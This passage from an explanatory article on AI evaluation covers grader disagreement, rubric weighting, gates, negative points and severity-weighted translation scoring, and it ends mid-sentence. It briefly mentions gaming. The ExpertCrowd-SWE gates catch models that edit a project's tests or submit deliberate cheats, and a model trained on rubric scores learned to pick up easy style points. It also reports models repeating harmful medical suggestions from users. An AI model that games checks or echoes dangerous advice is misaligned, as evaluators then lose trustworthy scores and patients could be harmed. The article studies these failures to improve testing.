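GPT-5 gave more answers that annotators thought mildly harmful and fewer that they thought extremely harmful, so it looks worse on the first line and slightly better on the second. Different panels rated the two generations of models, so part of the rise from 19 to 27 percent could have occurred because the second panel was quicker to choose "mildly harmful".

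In software security, CVSS assessors still disagree about severity even though they all answer the same set questions. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) first asked three assessors, all with more than six years' experience, which questions and types of flaw often cause disagreement, then surveyed 18 other experienced users. A single different answer, such as whether opening an email counts as an action by the victim, can move a flaw from Critical to High.

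### Psychiatrists who wanted different things

Experts can also disagree because they want different things from a good answer. Jafari and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that four AI models had given to invented users with mental health problems. After spending 90 minutes together going through the scales and practising, the psychiatrists separately rated eight aspects of each answer from 1 to 5.

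Agreement was poor on every aspect. Alpha was about zero for the severity of potential harm and −0.20 for "boundaries", meaning how clearly an answer stated the limits of an AI. Measured by intraclass correlation, only 27 percent of the variation in all the ratings came from differences between the answers, and the rest came from the raters and chance.

The zero for severity is partly due to how similar the answers were, as with the red-team ratings. The psychiatrists' severity ratings differed from their shared average by only 0.37 to 0.55 points, depending on the model. The psychiatrists also seem to have distinguished little between severity and likelihood, since their ratings of the two correlated at 0.91.

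The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers where a mistake would matter most. Their scores differed by an average of about 0.60 points for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for answers about ADHD. Jafari and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists differ in how much risk they will tolerate and how firmly they think an AI should direct someone in a crisis.

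In interviews, one psychiatrist said they always asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold answer would make the person close the chat and not try again. The third emphasised how little an AI knows about a user's culture and circumstances, and gave high marks for boundaries only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, which few did. The third psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that the first psychiatrist rated 4.

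The negative alpha mostly reflects the gap between the psychiatrists' usual marks, which was 1.7 points between the most lenient and the strictest. Jafari and colleagues interpret it as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, others systematically scored low, but someone who gives nearly every answer a 2 can't be ranking the answers in the opposite order from the others.

This dispute would be easy to narrow. Whether an answer reminds the user that it comes from an AI is a question of fact, so three psychiatrists would hardly ever disagree about it. The developer could set a policy on whether every answer must include the reminder, instead of leaving each rater to decide 360 times. The tension between a safe answer and a warm one is harder to remove, because a psychiatrist can't determine from a rubric, however it is worded, which matters more to a suicidal user at that moment.

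The harm ratings are hard to interpret because the paper describes 5 as the best score on every scale but later treats high harm scores as meaning more harm. The third psychiatrist, the strictest of the three on boundaries, gave the highest harm scores, so it is unclear whether they saw the most harm in the answers or the least.

### When the grader has to guess the context

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, gives physicians less room to apply their own standards. They decide only whether an answer meets a criterion, and the test assigns points to each criterion separately. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases, where a case was one criterion applied to one answer.

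To find out why the decisions varied, Borgohain and Mariathas divided their variance into three parts.

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| The physician (some say "met" more often than others) | 2.4% |
| The criterion (some are harder to meet) | 15.8% |
| Everything else, specific to the case | 81.8% |

Differences in how strict the physicians were therefore explain very little of the variation. The 81.8 percent includes variation in answer quality as well as disagreement. The calculation has no term for how good each answer was, so it also counts cases where every physician agreed that one answer met a criterion and another didn't.

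After a rough correction based on the published figures, about 60 percent of the variation comes from disagreement over the same case. Two physicians judging the same case disagreed about 22 percent of the time. For yes-or-no labels, the variance within a case is half that rate, or 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18. The same figures imply a chance-corrected agreement of a little under 0.4, much lower than the raw agreement rate of 78 percent would suggest.

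A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they involved, which made it possible to compare rates of disagreement:

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Medicine has no settled answer | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

An example helps explain the result. Suppose a user asks whether their mother can take ibuprofen, without giving any other details. A physician who pictures a healthy woman of 50 may accept a simple yes, while one who pictures a woman of 80 with kidney disease may consider the same answer dangerous. If the user asks instead about a treatment whose benefits are still unproven, both physicians know the evidence is lacking and can agree that a good answer should say so.

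Missing context may explain only part of the disagreement. Criteria about whether the model asked for more information had the highest rate of disagreement of any group, at 30 percent. These criteria probably apply most often to prompts that lack context, so the physicians may have disagreed about the criteria rather than about the patient. The labels for uncertainty also explain only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement. Medical specialty explained no more, with no significant difference between any two of the 26 specialties.

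Some of the disagreement may arise because individual physicians are inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice. For samples with atypia, a borderline abnormality, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53 percent of the time. No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement comes from such inconsistency. Showing graders a few repeated cases would be an easy way to find out.

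### Settling a dispute

Whatever causes graders to disagree, a tester who wants a single result needs a rule for settling the disagreement, and the choice of rule can change the result more than switching models would. In the second part of *DisaBench*, three models answered the 175 prompts, and two annotators labelled each of the 525 answers harmful or safe. They disagreed on 143 answers, with an average kappa of 0.31, and a fifth rater decided those cases. Kim and colleagues report harm rates of 17.5 and 23.6 percent, and the rates under three other rules can be calculated from their counts.

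| Rule for disputed answers | Harmful answers | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Call them safe | 67 of 525 | 12.8% |
| Leave them out | 67 of 382 | 17.5% |
| Let a fifth rater decide | 124 of 525 | 23.6% |
| Count each as half harmful | 138.5 of 525 | 26.4% |
| Call them harmful | 210 of 525 | 40.0% |

Leaving out the disputed answers removes a disproportionate number of harmful ones. The fifth rater judged 40 percent of the disputed answers harmful, compared with 17.5 percent of the answers on which the annotators agreed.

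Adjudication gives every answer a definite label, but one person decides all the difficult cases. The fifth rater knew about red-teaming but had no personal experience of disability, and flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose own experience matched the harm. The 23.6 percent figure may therefore be too low. Kim and colleagues recommend using several adjudicators in future. The three models ranked in the same order whether the disputed answers were left out or adjudicated, so the choice affects the rate more than the ranking.

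A majority vote needs at least three graders, and 94 percent of the HealthBench cases had only two. It also overrides a lone grader who noticed an error the others missed. In the translation study, missed errors were more common than underrated ones, so a single "critical" among several "fine" labels is worth checking before the vote. The lone grader can point out the error so that the others can rate it. If they still think it minor, they will at least have seen it before voting.

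Averaging has the same weakness. Harm ratings of 1, 1 and 5 average 2.3, which looks like a mild failure even though none of the graders thought it was one. Jafari and colleagues similarly object that an average of the three psychiatrists' ratings may represent a view that no psychiatrist holds.

Averaging works better when the differences are random. If a single rating has reliability *r*, the average of *k* ratings has reliability

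*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

A single psychiatrist's ratings had a reliability (*r*) of 0.27. Averaging three psychiatrists' ratings raises that to 0.53, and it would take nine to reach 0.75, which counts as excellent. For boundaries, where *r* was 0.09, it would take 32. Averaging that many ratings would make the score stable, but it wouldn't settle whether a chatbot has to say that it is an AI.

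Taking the most severe label anyone gives is the most cautious rule, and it suits a first search for failures that could kill someone. Its main fault is that adding graders raises the number of outputs counted as critical failures. If ten graders each wrongly mark 2 percent of harmless outputs as critical, and their mistakes are independent, the rule will flag about 18 percent of those outputs. A company that doubled its number of graders would seem to have a more dangerous model. Results are comparable only if the number of graders stays the same, and somebody should review the flagged outputs before they count towards the final failure rate.

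The most serious category is usually small, so relabelling a few items can noticeably change a model's score. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026), clinicians sorted harmful medical suggestions by whether the likely harm was mild, moderate, severe or death. The researchers then measured how many of these suggestions AI models repeated after a user had made them. The published percentages imply that only 27 suggestions were labelled "death", so each one accounts for 3.7 percentage points of a model's score in that category. GPT-4o repeated 78 percent of them, and Gemini 3 Pro, at its high reasoning setting, repeated 11 percent. Moving two or three suggestions between "severe" and "death" wouldn't close that gap, but it could easily change the order of two models that were 5 points apart.

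If testers publish every grader's label alongside the final one, they don't have to commit to one rule for combining labels. A hospital could count an answer as critical if any physician labeled it critical, while a researcher comparing two models could use the majority label. Readers can't apply either rule if the report gives only an average.

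## How can a rubric stop minor criteria from outweighing an essential one?

Even when graders agree on every criterion in a rubric, the total can favour the wrong answer, because it also depends on how much each criterion counts. Most rubrics use a weighted sum. With *K* criteria, an answer's score is

*s* = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*v*ₖ

where *v* is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is the criterion's weight. The weights add up to 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1.

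Many testers give every criterion the same weight, which can let a wrong answer outscore a correct one. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two answers to a question about the capital of France. One says only "Paris". The other names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing.

| Criterion | Plain, correct answer | Friendly, wrong answer |
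|---|---|---|
| Names the right capital | 1 | 0 |
| Has a heading | 0 | 1 |
| Has a friendly closing | 0 | 1 |
| Score with equal weights | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Suppose a rubric has two minor criteria and counts correctness *a* times as much as each of them. If a correct answer meets neither minor criterion and a wrong answer meets both, the correct answer scores *a*/(*a* + 2) and the wrong one 2/(*a* + 2), so the correct answer scores higher only if *a* is greater than 2. If the rubric also rewards bold type and only the wrong answer uses it, *a* has to be greater than 3. In general, *a* must exceed the number of minor criteria that only the wrong answer meets. Criteria that both answers meet don't affect which one scores higher.

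A weight that is high enough for an essential criterion in a short rubric can be too low in a long one. In *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), experts weighted the criteria for 203 research tasks from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. An essential criterion weighted 1 therefore counts only ten times as much as a trivial one weighted 0.1, and eleven such trivial criteria would outweigh it. Each task has about 20 criteria, though few tasks may have that many trivial ones. The experts also labelled some criteria "must have", but the label doesn't affect the score, so a report that fails one loses only that criterion's weight.

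Overlapping criteria cause a similar problem. In another of Yang and colleagues' examples, an answer that explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer hours loses to a less informative answer whose single recommendation meets three criteria that test for much the same thing. The overlap unintentionally triples the weight of what is effectively one criterion.

### Setting weights by comparison

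A tester can ask a language model to assign the weights, but it then has to judge all the criteria at once and turn its judgement into numbers. Yang and colleagues ask it only which of two criteria matters more for the question at hand. Their method has four steps:

1. The model compares every pair of criteria twice, once in each order. If its two verdicts disagree, the pair counts as a tie.
2. A program enters the results in a matrix with a row and a column for each criterion. An entry is α if the row's criterion is more important, 1/α if it is less important and 1 for a tie. The tester chooses α, a fixed number greater than 1.
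3. The program computes the matrix's principal eigenvector and scales it to add up to 1. This gives the weights. Each weight is proportional to the sum of its row, after multiplying every entry by the weight of that column's criterion.
4. The program checks whether the comparisons contradict each other. If they do, the model repeats them with its earlier verdicts and reasons in view, and the program keeps the new matrix only if it is more consistent.

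With α = 3, the rubric for the French capital gives this matrix:

| | Capital | Heading | Closing | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Heading | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Closing | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

The correct answer now wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

The consistency check uses the matrix's largest eigenvalue, λ. It equals *K* when the comparisons fit together perfectly, and is larger when they don't. The consistency index is

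CI = (λ − *K*) / (*K* − 1)

The index is 0 for the matrix above. If the model had ranked the capital above the heading and the heading above the closing, the index would be 0.07. That order is sensible, but full consistency would require the capital to count nine times as much as the closing, which a fixed ratio of 3 can't express. If the model had also ranked the closing above the capital, the rankings would be circular, the index would be 0.67, and all three weights would be equal. Yang and colleagues divide the index by its average for random matrices of the same size, and have the model try again if the result is above a threshold.

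The table shows how often the method's rubric score favoured the answer known to be better in each pair, across six test sets of paired answers.

| Test set | Equal weights | Model assigns numbers | Model assigns broad levels | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench (misleading surface features) | 77.1% | 77.8% | 78.2% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA (scholarly questions) | 58.3% | 58.9% | 60.4% | 61.2% |
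| JudgeBench (knowledge, reasoning, maths, code) | 76.2% | 77.0% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.6% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 72.3% | 74.6% | 76.2% |

Pairwise comparison gained an average of 2.6 percentage points over equal weights, while asking the model for numerical weights gained 0.2. Asking it to sort the criteria into broad levels of importance gained 1.5, so a tester can get more than half the benefit with much less work. Pairwise comparison takes 90 requests for ten criteria and 1,560 for 40, but the weights can be reused for every answer to the same question.

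Yang and colleagues chose α and the threshold separately for each test set, which may have inflated their results slightly. But every α they tried from 2 upwards did better than the best rival method on average across four of the sets. The results also depend on the model that checks whether an answer meets each criterion. With other models doing the checking, switching from equal weights had effects ranging from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 4.6.

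Better weights still don't guarantee the right result. With α = 3 and four minor criteria that only the wrong answer meets, the correct answer scores 3/7 and loses again. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that in fields such as medicine, the model may be unable to identify which criterion matters more.

### Gates and blockers

Some failures should sink an answer whatever else is good about it. A rubric can treat such a failure as a gate, like the one in Anthropic's jailbreak scale, or as a blocker, which caps the score below full marks. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, use both to grade AI models on 100 programming tasks, each written by an engineer who knows the project. They wanted the grade to reflect whether a maintainer would accept the change. The score for one attempt is

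- 0, if any gate fails
- the smaller of Σ*w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ and κ, if the gates hold but a blocker fails
- Σ*w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ otherwise.

Here *c*ᵢ is the score on a criterion, from 0 to 1, *w*ᵢ is its weight, and κ is the cap, for example 0.60. Typical gates require that the project's own tests still pass and that the model hasn't edited them. Fourteen of the tasks have gates.

A gate multiplies the total for the minor criteria by zero when an answer fails the essential one. The answer then scores zero however many minor criteria it meets, so nobody has to recalculate the weights when minor criteria are added.

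Gates in ExpertCrowd-SWE carry no weight, which can cause problems in other rubrics. If correctness were only a gate in the French example, the wrong answer would score 0, but so would the plain correct answer, which has no heading or friendly closing. Correctness has to be a weighted criterion as well as a gate, so that the correct answer scores 1/3 and the wrong one scores 0.

A blocker offers less protection. A cap of 0.60 lowers the wrong answer's score from 0.67 to 0.60, which is still higher than the right answer's 0.33. For the right answer to rank first, the cap must be lower than the lowest score an acceptable answer could get. The blockers in ExpertCrowd-SWE are only meant to keep a change that lacks something essential from earning full credit.

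Seven models made 3,495 scored attempts. Blockers capped the scores of 274 (7.8 percent), and gates reduced 80 (2.3 percent) to zero. Without these rules, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 71.0 percent instead of 67.3, and GPT-6 Astra 66.6 instead of 63.7, but the models' ranking would have been the same. Vrdoljak and colleagues say the rules lowered the strongest models' scores most because those models had more points to lose. Grok 4.6, a partial exception, came last but lost 2.9 points, as many as GPT-6 Astra, partly because it failed more gates than any other model.

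### When the gate is wrong

A judge's mistakes lower scores more when a criterion is a gate, meaning that an answer that fails it gets zero overall. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 5 percent of good answers on some criterion. If that criterion has a weight of 0.3, the mistakes lower the average score by 1.5 points out of 100. If the criterion is a gate and the answers would otherwise score 90, the same mistakes lower the average by 4.5 points. With five such gates and independent mistakes, about 23 percent of good answers would wrongly get zero.

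Mistakes of this kind often aren't random. If a test rejects one valid way of solving a problem, a model that tends to use that solution can score zero on every attempt. In an ExpertCrowd-SWE task about cancelling jobs in the queueing library Asynq, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6 scored zero on all five attempts, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6 percent. Vrdoljak and colleagues present this as the clearest case of gates catching behaviour that ordinary tests would reward. They may be right, and DeepSeek's score shows that the task is feasible. But repeated zeros can also come from a broken grader, as they note in their instructions to task authors, so the case deserves a second look. They plan to have an independent judge audit a sample of attempts.

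In ordinary pass/fail grading, every test is in effect a gate, because failing one test fails the whole task. Vrdoljak and colleagues cite two OpenAI audits that show how often such tests can be faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI reported material flaws in the tests or instructions of 59.4 percent of the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems it had audited. In July, it estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks in another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, were broken.

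On every task, ExpertCrowd-SWE requires the author's solution to score 1 and an untouched copy of the project to score 0. On 30 tasks the grader must also reject a deliberate cheat, and on 35 it must accept a valid solution that differs from the author's. That last check is the most useful for finding a gate that is too strict, but 65 tasks don't have it.

AI judges are riskier for deciding whether an answer fails an essential criterion. The best of 11 judge set-ups that Wang and colleagues tried agreed with human experts on only 84 percent of individual criteria. Asking another AI judge to confirm the verdict may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined the errors that Jev, a model built for choosing between fixed answers, made most confidently. When ordinary AI judges graded the same items, 96 percent of their verdicts repeated Jev's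 error, compared with the 50 percent expected if their errors were independent. Where possible, a person or a program should confirm the failure before an answer loses its whole score.

A gate can also pass a bad answer, and the weighted sum then determines its score. This is another reason to give an essential criterion a high weight as well as a gate.

### Negative points

HealthBench deducts points for harmful advice. Its physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with each criterion worth between −10 and +10 points. Criteria have positive values if they describe something a good answer should do and negative values if they describe something it shouldn't. The score is the total points received, including deductions, divided by the total positive points available.

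A hypothetical rubric for the paracetamol question shows how this works.

| Criterion | Points | Correct dose, nothing else | Tenfold dose, otherwise complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right dose | +8 | 8 | 0 |
| Gives the maximum number of doses a day | +5 | 0 | 5 |
| Warns about other medicines that contain paracetamol | +4 | 0 | 4 |
| Sets out clear steps | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| Recommends a dangerous dose | −10 | 0 | −10 |
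| Score, out of 20 | | 40% | 10% |

Without the negative criterion, the dangerous answer would have scored 60 percent and the correct one 40. With it, getting the dose wrong lowers an answer's score by 18 points, because the answer fails to earn 8 and loses another 10. Enough other criteria could still outweigh that difference. If the rubric had four more criteria worth 3 points each and only the dangerous answer met them, it would score 44 percent and the correct one 25.

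A penalty larger than all the positive points together would stop minor criteria from outweighing an essential one. *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark of 100 research questions, has penalties of −50 for harmful clinical guidance and up to −500 for dangerous recommendations. If a rubric has 30 positive criteria worth 10 points each, a penalty of 500 cancels even a perfect score. DRACO also sets negative totals to zero, so the penalty works exactly like a gate, and a judge who applies it by mistake does as much damage as one who wrongly fails a response at a gate.

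Accounts of HealthBench differ on whether it also sets negative scores to zero. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) says that every answer's score is limited to the range from 0 to 1. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the official method as limiting only the average over all conversations, and *InclusionMed* (2026) reports the same for a later version, HealthBench Professional. A model that scored 90 percent on one conversation and −50 percent on another would average 45 percent if each score were limited, but 20 percent if only the average were.

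If scores can't fall below zero, an answer already at zero loses no more points for further harm. *NPCBench* (2026), a test of advice about a cancer of the nose and throat, has this limit but also reports how often major errors occur. Negative points also depend on the grader's verdict, and HealthBench's physicians disagreed on more than a fifth of their verdicts.

### Auditing what a rubric rewards

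Before using a rubric, a tester can count how many criteria of each kind it contains. DRACO's rubrics contain 3,934 criteria, of which 556 (14 percent) concern presentation. But these counts don't show how many points each kind contributes in practice.

In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used these rubrics to grade a system that combines three models' answers into one. The system averaged about 71 out of 100, with 73.00 points of credit minus 2.01 points of penalties.

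| Section of the rubric | Criteria | Share of criteria | Points earned | Share of credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 2,048 | 52% | 38.65 | 53% |
| Breadth and depth | 855 | 22% | 16.58 | 23% |
| Presentation | 556 | 14% | 12.53 | 17% |
| Citations | 475 | 12% | 5.24 | 7% |

Presentation accounts for a somewhat larger share of the credit than of the criteria. The systems in DRACO's own tests also did best on presentation, where the best system got 90 percent of the available score, compared with 68 percent for factual accuracy. In the study by Wu and colleagues, models earned little credit for citations, probably in part because they couldn't search the web.

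The system lost 27 points by failing to earn credit, mostly for facts and depth. It lost another 2.01 points to penalties, and because 1.76 of those were for presentation, the penalties alone would make presentation look like its main weakness. DRACO's rubrics average 0.4 negative criteria about facts per question, compared with 1.8 about presentation. An answer that makes a false statement therefore usually loses only the credit it would have earned for the true one.

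An audit can also show whether minor criteria decided a comparison. The combined answers beat those of Claude Opus 5 by 0.47 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Facts added 0.56 points to this lead. Presentation slightly reduced it, because the combined answers earned 0.08 points more in presentation credit but lost 0.19 more in presentation penalties.

Another check is to compare the weighted score with the share of criteria an answer satisfies. On DRACO's medical questions, two versions of Perplexity's research system both satisfied 79.2 percent of the criteria, counting each avoided error as a satisfied criterion. Their weighted scores were 80.5 and 73.6 percent, so the lower-scoring version must have failed criteria that carried more weight. However, there were only six medical questions, and across all 100 questions the seven systems ranked in the same order on both measures.

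A section's name doesn't determine how serious its criteria are. DRACO's presentation criteria cover precise terminology and objective tone as well as format, and an imprecise term in a contract summary could mislead someone badly, so the tester still has to apply the counterfactual test to each criterion. Where a failure would be consequential, the tester should add up the points an answer could still earn from minor criteria. If that total exceeds the points lost for the failure, a wrong answer can score higher than a right one.

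This check matters even more when developers use rubric scores to train a model, because the model learns to earn the easiest points. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a small model this way in *Autorubric*, and its average score on 81 test prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The model improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, and still failed some about content and facts. Yang and colleagues found that weights affect the result of training. They trained another small model to maximise its rubric score and measured how often its answers beat a set of reference answers. This rate, corrected for length, rose from 16.7 to 19.1 percent with equal weights, and to 23.5 percent with weights from pairwise comparison.

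### Wording the criteria and running the judge

The paper on Autorubric, free software for grading with rubrics, recommends several ways to make the verdicts more reliable but tests only some of them.

A rubric can use atomic criteria, which each cover a single point. A criterion such as "gives the right dose in a clear table" can have only one weight, so an untidy table loses as many points as a dangerous dose. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, also has design principles that require criteria to be atomic, clear, measurable and independent of each other. Rao and Callison-Burch base this advice on earlier research and didn't compare atomic criteria with combined ones themselves.

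They also recommend anchored levels for criteria with more than two grades, with a description of what an answer must do to earn each grade. Autorubric leaves these descriptions to whoever writes the rubric and doesn't test whether they help. Its results show why graded criteria need care. On four such criteria, a Gemini judge chose the right level only 38 to 58 percent of the time, but was within one level 85 to 93 percent of the time. It was right 87 percent of the time on a yes-or-no criterion about factual accuracy, though this was the only yes-or-no criterion, so the difference could be due to its subject. Good wording may not be enough without training, since the students who marked essays slightly worse with a rubric hadn't been trained to use it.

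Rao and Callison-Burch did test the effect of showing the judge graded examples. On answers to university chemistry questions, five examples raised the share of correct verdicts from 78.0 to 80.7 percent. The examples corrected 54 of the 819 verdicts and spoiled 32. On a set of chatbot conversations, the effect depended on the judge:

| Judge | Change in accuracy from adding three examples |
|---|---|
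| GPT-5.4-nano | +2.7 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.1 points |

Each version of this test ran only once, so differences this small may be chance. Testers should try examples with their own judge before relying on them.

Autorubric also sends the judge a separate request for each criterion, so that a friendly closing is less likely to influence the verdict on the facts. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) gives more direct evidence for this step. In its exploratory test on school essays, scoring each aspect in a separate request halved the halo effect, though that doesn't prove the scores became more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch compared judges on nine sets of human-graded answers and reached the same main conclusions whether the judge saw one criterion at a time or the whole rubric. They note that separate requests cost more, though the cost rises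 far less than the number of requests.

Yang and colleagues set weights by having a model compare pairs of criteria, and separate requests worked better than a single one. When the model compared all the pairs in one request, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 78.3 to 75.8 percent, slightly below the result for equal weights.

The tester must also decide how to score a criterion when a judge can't tell whether an answer meets it. Autorubric can count the criterion as failed, give it no credit or partial credit, or skip it. Rao and Callison-Burch generally skipped such criteria in their tests. Skipping a criterion removes its points from both the points earned and the points possible. If a judge didn't know the capital of France, the friendly answer with the wrong city would score 100 percent and the correct answer would score zero. For an essential criterion, it is safer to withhold the score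 until somebody has checked the answer.

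## What does a severity-weighted score show, and what can it hide?

A rubric gives weights to criteria written in advance. Translation evaluators more often mark the errors they find and penalize each one according to its severity. The best-known scheme for this is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which European research projects developed between 2012 and 2018. An evaluator highlights each error in a translation, then records its severity and its type, such as a mistranslation, an omission or a grammatical mistake.

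MQM lets testers choose their own error types and penalties. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) uses the following ones, which later studies have often copied.

| Error | Penalty points |
|---|---|
| Major (a real error of translation or grammar) | 5 |
| Minor (a smaller imperfection) | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Segment too garbled to mark individual errors | 25 |
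| Neutral (purely a matter of opinion) | 0 |

A segment is a sentence or short passage, and a system's score is its average penalty per segment, so lower is better. Punctuation errors carry a low penalty, so these superficial flaws add little to the score. In translations from English to German, punctuation made up 20 percent of the errors but less than 2 percent of the penalty points.

Freitag and colleagues left out a "critical" level because what counts as critical often depends on context, and they expected evaluators to disagree about it. As a result, a reversed safety instruction receives the same 5-point penalty as a mistranslated word in a sports report.

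### Expert marking and crowd ratings

Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in entries to the 2020 contest at WMT, an annual machine translation conference. The contest's own raters had scored each segment from 0 to 100. For Chinese to English, those raters were crowdworkers who compared each segment with a reference translation instead of the Chinese original.

Expert marking moved the human Chinese–English translation from last place to first among the nine translations that both groups rated, and dropped the DiDi_NLP system from second to eighth. In the English–German contest, it raised a human paraphrase of an existing translation from tenth to third, behind two other human translations.

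The penalties probably had little to do with this. When other professional translators rated each segment from 0 to 6, their rankings were nearly the same as those from error marking, but crowdworkers using the same scale put the Chinese–English human translation seventh of ten. The evaluators' expertise therefore seems to have mattered more than the penalties. In English–German, all three human translations had fewer points than any machine translation for major errors and for minor ones, so they would have stayed ahead whatever the penalty for a major error.

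### What translation evaluations use now

WMT has since moved to a simpler method called Error Span Annotation. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Error Span Annotation*: evaluators mark each error as minor or major without naming its type, then give the segment their own score from 0 to 100. In their test, evaluators took a median of about 34 seconds per segment, compared with 49 for MQM. For its 2026 contest, WMT chose a contrastive version, in which evaluators see competing translations together (WMT, 2026).

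This method has no fixed penalties, but evaluators still have to weigh the errors themselves. Kocmi and colleagues found that counting a major error as 4.8 minor ones best reproduced the evaluators' scores. That seems to support the 5-to-1 ratio, but the scores may partly reflect a tutorial the evaluators had completed first. It told them to give 80 to a sentence with one minor error and 20 to a sentence with one major error, which made the deduction for a major error four times as large.

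WMT still uses fixed penalties in a separate contest for programs that find translation errors. Each translation starts at 100 and loses 10 points for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one, with a minimum score of zero.

### Six minor errors or one major error

Suppose a hospital has two translations of a letter to a patient who is about to have surgery. One has six clumsy phrases but gets all the instructions right. The other reads well but tells the patient to keep taking a blood thinner that the original says to stop. An evaluator marks six minor errors in the first and one major error in the second.

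| Penalties (minor, major) | Clumsy letter | Wrong instruction | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 6 | 5 | Wrong instruction |
| 2.5 and 10 | 15 | 10 | Wrong instruction |
| 1 and 10 | 6 | 10 | Clumsy letter |

The result changes when a major error carries a larger penalty than six minor ones combined. The MQM standard recommended a major penalty of 10, which is above that threshold, while Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 and chose 5, which is below it. They also limited each segment to five errors, so minor errors within one segment can at most equal a major one, but minor errors across a whole letter can still outweigh it.

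Freitag and colleagues chose a weight of 5 because it best balanced keeping the ranking of systems stable with telling the systems apart. This is a good statistical reason, but it doesn't settle how many clumsy phrases are as bad as a wrong instruction. That is a value judgement, and a hospital and a publisher of light fiction could reasonably make it differently.

Severity levels only rank errors, so a major error is worse than a minor one, but we don't know how many times worse. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of weights can matter. Professional translators rated errors in English–Russian translations from 1 to 5. If we add up these ratings, an error rated 4 counts a third more than one rated 3. To get an MQM score, Popov and colleagues treated 4 and 5 as major and 2 and 3 as minor, so the error rated 4 counted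 five times as much.

The same translators' work therefore produced three different rankings of the top three translations:

| Translation | Average of accuracy and fluency (higher is better) | MQM penalty (lower is better) | Sum of severities (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 83.94 | 9.38 | 12.15 |
| Dubformer | 83.87 | 8.21 | 11.25 |
| Claude 3.5 | 80.60 | 9.27 | 12.56 |

The human translation was the most fluent of the eight tested but third for accuracy. It ranked first when fluency counted for half the score, but third on the MQM penalty, which depends mostly on major errors and therefore on accuracy. Some of the gaps are tiny, and the three sums of severities are statistically indistinguishable.

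Sometimes the choice of penalties makes no difference. If a minor error costs *w* points and a major one costs *W*, then

total penalty = *w* × (all errors) + (*W* − *w*) × (major errors)

A translation with fewer errors overall and fewer major errors scores better whatever the penalties are, as long as a major error is penalized at least as heavily as a minor one. The hospital's choice depends on the penalties because the clumsy letter has more errors but fewer major ones. Both counts are worth comparing before debating how large the penalties should be.

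### Similar error rates, different severity

Testers can also look at how a model's errors are spread across the severity levels. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) did this for 21 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The test has 10,000 factual questions in eight fields, including law, history and finance. AI judges scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 in steps of 0.5. Getting somebody's middle name wrong scores 1, citing the wrong law scores 3, and inventing a court case scores 4.

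The table shows results for four of the models on about 4,000 of the questions, as errors per 1,000 answers.

| Model | Any error | 2.0 or higher | 3.0 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 592 | 56 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 587 | 69 | 4.3 |
| Ministral-14B | 586 | 100 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 607 | 96 | 9.8 |

Llama made errors only slightly more often than Qwen, but it made three times as many errors with a severity score of 3.0 or higher. Across all 21 models, Wang found 58 pairs whose overall error rates were within 5 percentage points of each other but whose rates of these serious errors differed by more than chance would explain. Wang also writes that models with similar error rates can differ tenfold in catastrophic errors, but in the published figures, the largest gap between two such models in errors scored 3.0 or higher is about 3.5-fold.

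Wang's main measure is a slope, *b*, borrowed from the study of earthquakes:

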